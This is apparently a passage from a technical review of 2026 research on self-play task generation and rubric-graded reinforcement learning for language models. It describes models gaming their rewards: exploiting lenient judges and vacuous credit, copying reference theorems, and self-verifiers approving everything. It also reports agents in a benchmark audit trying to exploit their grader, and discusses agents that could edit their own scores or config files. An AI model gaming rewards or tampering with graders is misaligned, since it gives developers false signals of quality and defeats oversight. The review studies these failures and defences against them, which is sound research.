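| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Author's claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Author's claim | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
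| Author's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the model learned in every run with the gate. Without the gate, it ended every run performing far worse than before training, and it also got worse at finding a program's input and at writing programs.

A group of 16 answers shows how the agreement reward can go wrong. Suppose a program prints 12, but the solver's most common answer is 15:

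| Answer | Times given | Truth reward | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 4 | 1 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| 15 | 10 | 0 | 10/16 = 0.625 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 2/16 = 0.125 |

The average agreement reward is 0.47, so training makes 15 more likely and the correct answer, 12, less likely. Eventually all 16 answers may be 15. Each then earns the highest possible reward, 16/16 = 1, even though accuracy is zero. Because the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing more from the task, and further training on it won't bring back the correct answer.

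The researchers track this failure by measuring the gap between the agreement reward and the solver's true accuracy. In the example, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. In both Python runs that used agreement without the gate, it reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps. With the gate on, agreement led mostly to correct answers. A likely reason is that correct answers to a task with a fixed output all match, while wrong ones tend to differ.

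The truth reward failed for another reason. Without the gate, the author wrote programs whose output depended on chance, for example on the order in which Python listed the members of a set. Such a program has no single correct output, so even a solver rewarded for correct answers can match the recorded output only by luck.

### What the simpler language ruled out

The simpler language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. The model had not seen the language in its earlier training, and the interpreter was deterministic. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse without the gate, so their collapse doesn't depend on any quirk of Python.

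In the simpler language, solvers rewarded for truth stayed close to their starting accuracy without the gate. The truth reward prevented collapse, though the solvers learned little or nothing. This supports the explanation that ambiguous programs caused their collapse in Python, and it limits the paper's claim that no reward is enough without a gate.

The gains in this language are less certain than the losses. Each score comes from 150 expressions, so chance moves it by about 4 points. The fall from 0.53 to 0.18 is much too large to be due to chance, but a rise to 0.60 could be.

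### Why a truthful author might speed up collapse

In Python, with the agreement reward and no gate, the solver collapsed in fewer steps when the task-writing model (the proposer) had a reward that used the interpreter's output. The paper calls this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. It suggests that a proposer rewarded this way writes cleaner, better-structured programs, and that the solver's answers to them converge faster, whether right or wrong. The solver is still rewarded for agreement, so the interpreter's output affects only which tasks the proposer writes.

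The evidence for the paradox is thin. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how quickly they got there, and the researchers report no repeat runs. In the simpler language, the solver ended with *higher* accuracy when the author's reward used the truth (0.38) than when it did not (0.18). The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's statement that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks.

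### Letting in some of the bad tasks

In another experiment, the gate admitted a randomly chosen share of the tasks that failed its check. The researchers tried seven shares between 0 and 1. The gate used the author's claims as its key, and the solver received the agreement reward.

Admitting 5% of the failing tasks widened the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate output-prediction tasks fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was 0.651 with 20% of the failing tasks admitted and 0.004 with 40%.

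An average over several kinds of test hid this collapse. At 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%. Developers who watched only the average would have kept training a model that could no longer do the task it was practising. The gap on the training tasks showed the problem much earlier, but measuring it requires the true answers.

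Waiting before relaxing the gate didn't help. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failing tasks. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a gate that stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the run in which admitting 5% from the start did almost no harm, so single runs may vary a lot.

The strict gate also had a limit, since a gate can keep out broken tasks but doesn't make an author write useful ones. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the author's tasks entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had practised enough on the stored tasks.

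### CompassPlay: rewarding useful tasks

The reward 1 − s depends only on how often the model solves a task, not on what the task teaches. If the expense assistant solves half of its tasks on conflicting policies and half of its tasks on multiplying eight-digit numbers, both kinds earn the task author the same reward, even though the policy tasks matter far more to the company.

*CompassPlay*, a paper from September 2026, describes a reward based on whether practising a task would also help with a set of *reference problems*. It uses *gradients*, which show how small changes to each of a model's weights would change its error on a given solution. Let g be the gradient for a correct solution to the new task and g_ref the average gradient for the reference solutions. A small training step of size η on the new task reduces the error on the reference problems by about η⟨g, g_ref⟩, where the brackets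 denote the inner product. The author's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

r = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 1 if both would change the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Because it divides by the lengths of the gradients, the model that writes the tasks can't raise its reward just by writing tasks with large gradients. Tasks that the solver always or never solves don't earn this reward.

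In the coding experiment, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. The author never saw them, and the solver trained only on programming tasks. The table gives average accuracy late in training.

| Training method | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Author rewarded for difficulty (three runs) | 56.9% | 47.7% |
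| Author rewarded for alignment with the reference problems (three runs) | 58.4% | 50.4% |

In mathematics, rewarding the task-writing model for difficulty was no better than leaving it untrained. The alignment reward did better than the difficulty reward in both subjects. The coding gain of 1.5 points is fairly convincing, but the mathematics gain of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 1.8, so it could be chance. The comparison also isn't quite equal, since only the alignment reward had access to mathematics problems.

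Calculating the gradients takes extra computation. A full run took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When both methods were limited to 69 GPU-hours, the gradient method's lead shrank to 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. A more direct method, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on each group of new tasks and measures how much it improves. *CompassPlay*'s version of SOAR needed 109 GPU-hours for only 20 steps, and its final coding score was below that of the untrained model.

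The reference problems must stay hidden from the author model, because it can copy them. In a second experiment, on theorems in the proof language Lean, the author model was given a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a related one. The known proof served as the reference, and the easiest way to match the gradient from that proof was to copy the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original, and near-copies fell below 0.5%. In one run of each method, the corrected method proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, and it reached 2,010 with 40% less computation.

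For the expense assistant, the reference set could be a few dozen real claims settled by finance staff. The model would get a higher reward for writing a new task if practising it helped with the real claims. This would steer the model towards useful subjects, but somebody would still have to make sure that the new tasks had correct answers.

### When no interpreter can check the answers

All the successful runs in *Survive or Collapse* depended on an interpreter. In one of them, neither reward used the interpreter, but the gate did. Company policies have no such check, and when the model that writes a task also writes the program that checks it, as in the Self-Challenging Agent, the program may repeat the model's mistake.

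*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a November 2026 review by Yu, Mou and colleagues, finds that most self-play research covers fields with automatic checks, such as programming and mathematics. In other fields, researchers have to use weaker signals, and Yu and colleagues warn that majority votes can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong.

Using the majority answer as the key can work surprisingly well at first, because even when the key is wrong, other wrong answers correctly earn no reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a case where only 37% of majority answers were right at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were. For example, if three of 16 answers are 15 and the others are 13 different numbers, all wrong, the key is wrongly 15 but those 13 answers correctly get nothing. R-Zero has less of this protection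 because it keeps a question only if at least three of ten answers match the key, so when the key is wrong, at least 30% of the rewards are wrong too.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer another reason why majority votes can work. A model trains on many problems at once, and unrelated mistakes push its weights in different directions and largely cancel out. In five models, the combined update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true labels didn't change that direction either, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length did.

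The expense assistant's habit of following the newest document is a common rule of this kind. When the older document governs, most of the assistant's answers are likely to be wrong in the same way, so the mistakes would not cancel out in a vote. Training the assistant on its own votes would then strengthen the habit that the new tasks were meant to correct.

Gupta and Joshi report that on large training sets, every reward a model derived from its own answers eventually led to collapse, within about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. Average accuracy can also hide the damage. Across three models, it stayed level or rose even though 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% were newly solved. These studies mostly used existing problems,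 so they don't include the risk that a model that writes its own tasks will shift towards tasks with wrong answer keys.

Having the model verify its own answers creates another shortcut. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how such a model can raise its reward by grading more leniently, until it approves almost everything. *Sci-CoE* (2026) argues similarly that on scientific questions, a verifier rewarded whenever answers pass can end up with trivial checks of their format.

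A separate judge avoids that shortcut but makes its own errors. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples where length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. The judges preferred the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time. With rubrics, they did so 64% to 84% of the time, which still leaves many errors for a solver to exploit.

Limited outside checking can help a great deal. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the system used a majority answer only if Lean could verify a proof of it, and the results nearly matched training on true answers (35.40 compared with 35.56). In another, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately instead of at random. Methods that added no outside information delayed collapse but couldn't correct a consensus that was consistently wrong. A company that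 can check only some of its assistant's practice claims should therefore include claims on which all the assistant's answers agree, because voting can't reveal a mistake there.

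## Training experiments on gaming a rubric

When no program can check an answer, developers can have a judge mark it against a rubric and use the marks as the reward. They can then train models on medical advice, scientific explanations or the expense assistant's notes to employees. But the model also earns reward for anything that the judge or the rubric gets wrong. Several groups ran experiments in 2026 to find out how much models learn to exploit these errors.

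### From marks to a reward

Let g_k be 1 if the judge finds that an answer meets criterion k, and 0 otherwise, and let w_k be the criterion's weight. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k.

An undesirable property, such as "invents a rule", has a negative weight w_k, and an answer earns |w_k| for avoiding it. The reward is the total earned divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so it lies between 0 and 1.

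Suppose the expense assistant writes that the March policy applies because it takes precedence, and that the manager will now review the claim. The assistant doesn't cite the sentence that gives that policy precedence.

| Criterion | Weight | Correct mark | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the March policy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites the sentence on precedence | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tells the employee what happens next | 1 | 1 | 1 |
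| **Reward** | | 4/6 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1 |

The judge has given credit for a claim that the answer does not support. An answer with the right citation would also score 1, so training does not reward the assistant for finding the right sentence to cite. Training could also discourage citations, since an answer that cites the wrong sentence might lose marks.

### Judges that err and rubrics that leave things out

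In this example, the judge wrongly marked a criterion as met. A rubric can also omit something that matters, so that even a perfect judge rewards the wrong answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, Scale AI, May 2026) measured the two problems separately.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its marks were not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly met criteria that all three panel members rejected.

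| Training judge | Agreement with the panel (medical, science) | Rejected share, medical | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83%, 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger models had the same problem. With GPT-4o mini as the medical judge, the share rose by about 25 points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

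Some of this rise could occur without any new gaming. Once a model stops improving, it meets few new criteria, so random errors by the judge account for a larger share of the new credits. The scores are firmer evidence. Under GPT-4o mini, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. The paper reports this loss as a quarter of the earlier gain, but its table implies a fifth. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the model reached 31.9% and kept nearly all of its gain.

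The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical experts, and on a standard measure of agreement the panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o mini scored 76.3. Some of the credits that GPT-OSS-120B gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. However, the experts had graded answers from older models, and the panel may have a larger advantage on answers from models trained against a judge.

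The wrong credits were of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers:

- The answer met only part of a criterion with several parts.
- The judge inferred something that the answer never stated, as in the expense example.
- The answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

GPT-4o mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

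The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the trained model the rubric, have it write answers, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the two probabilities get closer. When they stop getting closer, training has probably stopped helping. Within each run, this measure correlated at 0.91 or higher with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. The training judge's score peaked only at or near the end, so it gave no earlier sign to stop.

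To study what the rubrics omitted, the researchers had the panel compare answers from before and after the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. They were also nearly three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

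When the panel judged answers without the rubric, its instructions were to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Patients may well want the same, but these instructions biased the panel against long answers.

The stronger training judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. So a stronger judge prevents most wrongly awarded credit and reduces the damage from an incomplete rubric, but it can't supply the missing criteria.

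A judge that applies a rubric as written can't correct a rubric that is wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question asked for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents contained no trials on preventing infection, but the model's rubric gave full marks on that criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. The judge followed the rubric and gave 100 to an answer written to exploit it, but only 36 to an honest answer explaining that no figure could be derived.

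Across 150 such questions, the attacking model found a successful exploit for between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. These rates also depend heavily on which model checks whether an answer is dishonest. On a harder set of 45 questions, the same answers gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76% with three different checking models. The study involved no training, so it shows which flaws a model could exploit but not how often a model would learn to exploit them.

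The choice of judge in training can also affect a model's scores on tests that don't need a judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports training with the same set of rubrics but five different judges. The resulting models answered between 34.5% and 40.6% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions with fixed answers.

Training on a rubric can still improve answers. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), judges that didn't see the rubric scored models that search documents before answering slightly higher after training with a rubric than without one. Average answer quality rose from 74.3% to 75.5% in one setting and from 75.3% to 76.2% in another.

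### Watching the gap between two judges

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an August paper also from Scale AI, tracked how the gaming developed during training. GPT-4o mini provided the training reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another model family, graded the same answers to separate test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much per token, so the researchers could afford it for these checks but not for every training answer.

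In medicine, both scores for Qwen3-8B rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

A constant bias in either judge can't produce this pattern. Suppose the training judge always scores 20 points too high and the stronger judge always scores 5 points too low. If true quality goes from 40 to 50 and then down to 45, the training judge's scores are 60, 70 and 65, and the stronger judge's are 35, 45 and 40. Both sets of scores rise and fall together, and the gap stays at 25 points.

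The gap could widen without any gaming if a judge's bias grows with the score. If the stronger judge gives answers only half the marks they deserve, its score will rise from 20 to 30 as true quality rises from 40 to 60, and the gap between it and an accurate judge will grow from 20 to 30 points. Scores that move in opposite directions are therefore better evidence of gaming than a growing gap.

Even then, the stronger judge could be wrong. If it penalizes long lists more than a doctor would, the scores it gives will fall as the model learns to write lists. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out such a bias, but they point out that the late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which suggests a real decline. In science, every late answer also reached the length limit, so some of the lost marks may have been for content that was cut off.

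The reference judge should come from a different model family than the training judge because a related judge may share its errors. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training lowered scores on physicians' criteria by 8.2 points when graded by a judge from the training judge's family, and by 28.1 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from another family.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the need for a stronger judge by adding a known bias. They gave a model a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They could then subtract the bonus to see how the original judge's score changed. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. It didn't in the other two, probably because it rarely produced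 the feature by chance.

Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It started later for features found mostly in bad answers than for features about as common in good answers as in bad ones. After training with a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training. An agent that read the training records, but never saw the bonus or the original score, dated the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five of the six cases and was 82 steps late in the other.

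### Hiding part of the rubric

With a fixed rubric, a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, earns the same reward at every training step. Rubric Dropout makes that reward unreliable by removing a random share of the criteria at each step before calculating the reward, always keeping at least three. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria because GRPO compares them with one another. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

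Suppose the method hides half the criteria. One answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. Both lead by 2 points on average, but the first lead is either 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. The model should therefore learn more slowly from answers that depend on one trick. The researchers present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

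The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, in percent.

| Model | Medical, full rubric | 30% hidden | 50% hidden | Science, full rubric | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The method needs no extra calls to the judge and hardly changed the score on the training prompts. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, with half the criteria hidden, the 8B model fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria left the 8B model slightly worse off than hiding none.

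The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Only one setup, the 4B medical model with half the criteria hidden, was run twice. The first run produced the paper's largest medical gain, 3 points, but the second, with the same settings, scored 23.1, no better than with the full rubric. The gains in science are larger and appear at every model size.

Dropout also barely changed the best score during training. The 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% with the full rubric and 31.5% with half of it hidden. Developers who can run regular checks with a stronger judge could instead stop the full-rubric run near its peak, although picking the best of 30 checks slightly overstates that peak.

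Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test the same thing, hiding each with a probability of one half removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group together. The researchers report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from comparing it with the weaker of the two 4B medical runs. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

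Hiding a rubric's criteria can't add missing ones. If the expense rubric has no criterion for whether the assistant told the employee the truth, scoring on a random selection of its criteria won't reward honesty.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, an October paper, describe a way to look for missing criteria before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, works as follows:

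1. A model writes a first rubric from the user's request.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
3. A judge checks that the answer really gets full marks.
4. A quality judge that doesn't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
5. If so, a repair agent changes the rubric.
6. The system accepts the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact.

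The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The first rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the answer got full marks until the system added a criterion. For the taxi claim, an attack might expose a rubric that gives full marks to a note falsely telling the employee that the manager has already approved the claim.

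The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. With RubricArmor's rubrics, the better answer scored higher in 77.1% of cases, averaged over nine sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. The attacker has to write actual answers with deliberate defects. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

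The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but some leads were tiny. On one length-adjusted measure of how often a judge prefers the model's answers, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 24.3% with RubricArmor and 22.8% with the next best method. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 42.4% and 42.2%.

These results are only indirect evidence of less gaming. The researchers didn't track the gap between a training judge and a stronger one, and their training and test judges, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, belong to the same family. RubricArmor also checks only for bad answers that get full marks, but under GRPO a bad answer with 80% of the marks still gets a positive signal if the rest of its group averages 60%.

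RubricArmor requires more computation than dropout, but the extra computation is needed only once per rubric. A round with a successful attack takes at least five more steps after the first rubric is written. The same model also acts as attacker, quality judge, repair agent and reviewer, so it can make the same mistake in every role.

Regrouping the criteria is another way to guard against gaming. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that regrouping alone raised a model's score by 7.9 points over ordinary rubric training, according to GPT-5.6 Luna. Other systems revise rubrics during training or, like *MetaRubric* (2026), remove credit for content that an answer leaves out entirely.

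### Agents that can reach their grader

Mahmoud and colleagues, Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor all trained models with at most 32 billion parameters to write a single answer for a judge to read, so the models could exploit the judge only through the text of that answer. An agent that works for hours may also be able to reach the grader's files, and hiding half the criteria would not stop an agent that can write its own score.

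*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, reports an audit of 20 tasks in which at least one agent tried to exploit the grader on 15 of them. None of the attempts earned any reward. They used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so an agent trained where such attempts succeed could learn that cheating takes much less work. The rubric experiments can't show how quickly it would learn this.

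Defences for such agents therefore have to control access as well as wording. *Multi-step SWE* attacked its own verifiers during development, much as RubricArmor attacks a rubric. Some of its checks also query the running program instead of relying on its configuration files, because the agent could edit those files without doing the work.

Comparing two judges' scores may not reveal this kind of gaming. If the expense assistant falsely records that it informed the manager, both judges will read the same record, and their scores may rise together.

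## Experiments that revise the criteria while the agent improves

A rubric becomes less useful as an agent improves, even if the agent never exploits it. Early in training, eight attempts at a claim might score anywhere from 0 to 1 on the expense rubric. Later, all eight score 1, even though some of the notes to the employee are clear and others are barely readable. GRPO rates each attempt relative to the others, so the assistant learns nothing more from them when their scores are equal.

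*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces RACE, a method for updating rubrics during training. In one training run with RACE, all eight answers received the same score in 24.5% of 32,653 groups. In 95.5% of those tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, so when scores tied, the rubric was usually too easy.

A fixed judge can stop being informative in the same way. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had an agent write research papers for a reviewing model that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the papers used to check progress. Its verdicts can't show whether the agent had become a better writer or had learned what this reviewer tends to accept.

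New criteria can separate the answers again, but the separation has to reflect quality. A criterion about the number of commas, for example, would spread the scores of eight expense notes without showing which notes are better. Whoever updates a rubric during training therefore needs a way to find real differences between answers and a way to preserve the rubric's original meaning.

### Three ways to rewrite a rubric

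Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, a June paper, train a rubric writer alongside the model that answers. Both roles use the same underlying model, each with its own small set of additional weights. At every step, the answering model writes four answers to a medical question, the rubric writer produces four rubrics, and a judge marks every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average mark. A rubric's reward is the average of four measures:

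- how widely the scores of the four answers spread;
- how much its criteria differ from one another;
- how similar a judge finds it to a rubric that doctors wrote for the same question;
- how much the answers improve, according to the doctors' rubric, when the model revises them with the new one.

The last two measures only loosely constrain a rubric's meaning. One rubric in the paper, for a question about urgent warning signs in a severe throat swelling, takes off 7 points for listing specific medical signs, such as noisy breathing, and 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. Another criterion in the same rubric adds 8 points for examples of emergency signs. The two deductions should be additions. The similarity measure may not have prevented this error because the topics match what a doctor would list.

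RACE needs no doctors' rubrics. One model both answers and writes rubrics, and the scores determine which of the two it practises:

1. The model writes a rubric and eight answers to a prompt, and a small frozen judge scores the answers.
2. If the scores differ enough, the model learns from them.
3. If the scores are nearly equal and the answers are too, RACE skips the group.
4. If the scores are nearly equal but the answers differ, RACE attributes the problem to the rubric. It stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a pair.
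5. Once too many groups have uniformly high scores, the model switches to writing new rubrics for the stored pairs. It returns to answering when the rubrics stop improving.

Let m_old be the gap between the two stored answers under the old rubric, and m the gap under a new one. The new rubric's reward is

m / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose the old rubric gave two expense notes scores of 0.92 and 0.90. A new rubric that gives them 0.95 and 0.85 widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.10 and earns the maximum of 1. A rubric that gives them 0.85 and 0.95 reverses the order and earns −1.

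So RACE holds fixed only the order that the old rubric produced. If the old rubric put the worse note first, a new rubric is rewarded for putting it first by a wider gap. Because of the limit of 1, a new rubric also earns the full reward just for reproducing any old gap of 0.05 or more, so the formula rewards a wider gap only when the old one was very small.

*MetaRubric*, also from October 2026, starts from a fault in judges that the researchers call *vacuous credit*, which means giving marks for information or an action that the answer doesn't contain. In the paper's main example, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric gives credit for asking where the patient lives. The model doesn't ask and only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it the credit anyway. Judges also often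 give vacuous credit for empty assurances and general safety advice on the right topic.

To measure the problem, they took 1,000 answers that the judges had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that one criterion required, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general statements instead, the two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. GPT-4o mini therefore withdrew credit only 11 percentage points more often when the required content was deleted than when the general statements were. These figures assume that GPT-5.5 removed everything relevant.

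MetaRubric has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. The remark about regional guidelines would get 0 for content, so it would get no credit even if the judge marked the criterion as satisfied. Since one judge gives all three scores, it could still score missing content as present. On most tasks, a small separate model therefore also tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the answer being judged, and its success adds to the reward.

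The rubric itself changes between stages of training. Types of criteria that the model often fails gain weight, by at most 20%, and a criterion marked "nice to have" can never outweigh a "must have". GPT-5.4 mini also proposes clearer wording after seeing the model's answers, for example "asks for the patient's location" in place of "considers the patient's location". The system accepts a new wording only if it passes two gates:

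- Verdicts under the new wording must agree better with reference verdicts on 20 held-out cases, by more than 2 percentage points. The reference verdicts use the original criteria, so a revision can't pass by lowering the standard to what the model already does.
- A reviewer must confirm that the wording keeps the original requirement, without weakening it or adding to it.

This is the most serious attempt of the three to limit revisions to clarifications. But GPT-5.4 mini writes the revisions, reviews them, supplies the reference verdicts and serves as the training judge. This model kept giving credit in 70% of cases after the required content was gone, so its reference verdicts may contain the same error that the revisions are meant to remove. With only 20 cases, a change in one can be enough to pass the first gate.

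### Gains over fixed rubrics

The table compares models trained with revised rubrics and models trained with fixed ones. The fixed rubrics for EvoRubrics are the doctors' own.

| System and model | Test | Fixed rubric | Revised rubric | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRubrics, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard, 1,000 conversations | 27.8% | 36.6% | DeepSeek-V3.2, using doctors' criteria |
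| EvoRubrics, Qwen3-8B | The same | 38.3% | 42.3% | The same |
| MetaRubric, Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA, 500 questions on medical abstracts | 72.4% | 78.4% | Expert labels |
| MetaRubric, Qwen3-8B | The same | 70.0% | 76.8% | Expert labels |
| MetaRubric, Gemma-e2b | The same | 51.6% | 72.0% | Expert labels |
| MetaRubric, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard, accuracy criteria only | 10.6% | 13.0% | GPT-5.5, using doctors' criteria |
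| RACE, Qwen3-8B | Average of eight benchmarks | 70.1–71.1% | 73.0% | Answer keys and executed code |

The gains for EvoRubrics are large, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the judge during training, so the model may have adapted to the judge's quirks. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once. A rubric writer that never learned still led to better results than the doctors' fixed rubrics, though worse than the full method. Some of the gain therefore comes from using rubrics the model wrote itself, not from revising them as the model improves. The full method took 60.5 hours, compared with 33.9 for the fixed rubrics.

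Without the doctors' rubrics in the rubric writer's reward, the 4B model still reached 34.0% on HealthBench Hard. On another medical test, RaR-Medicine, it scored only 41.7%, compared with 60.5% for the full system and 56.0% before training. But the model trained directly on the doctors' fixed rubrics did about as badly on RaR-Medicine, with 42.2%, so the absence of those rubrics from the reward can't be the only reason for the drop.

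The PubMedQA results are better evidence for MetaRubric, because experts had labelled the answers. However, MetaRubric's lead is much smaller against a stronger baseline. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, scored 76.6%, 76.4% and 70.8% with the three models without MetaRubric's changes, which leaves MetaRubric ahead by 1.8, 0.4 and 1.2 points. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of almost 2 points, and the researchers trained each model only once.

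RACE's result is an average over three runs and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the final answers. But some of the baseline scores came from earlier reports, and the result is sensitive to settings. When Chen and colleagues set shorter target lengths for the two phases, or a lower target for the share of groups to skip, the average fell to 71.4%, barely above the best fixed rubric. RACE also kept the share of groups with identical scores steady at about a quarter rather than reducing it, while the average spread within a group shrank slightly.

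### Whether the new criteria kept their meaning

These scores could rise even if the meaning of the criteria had changed. None of the three papers had people check the verdicts that changed between the first and last versions of a rubric.

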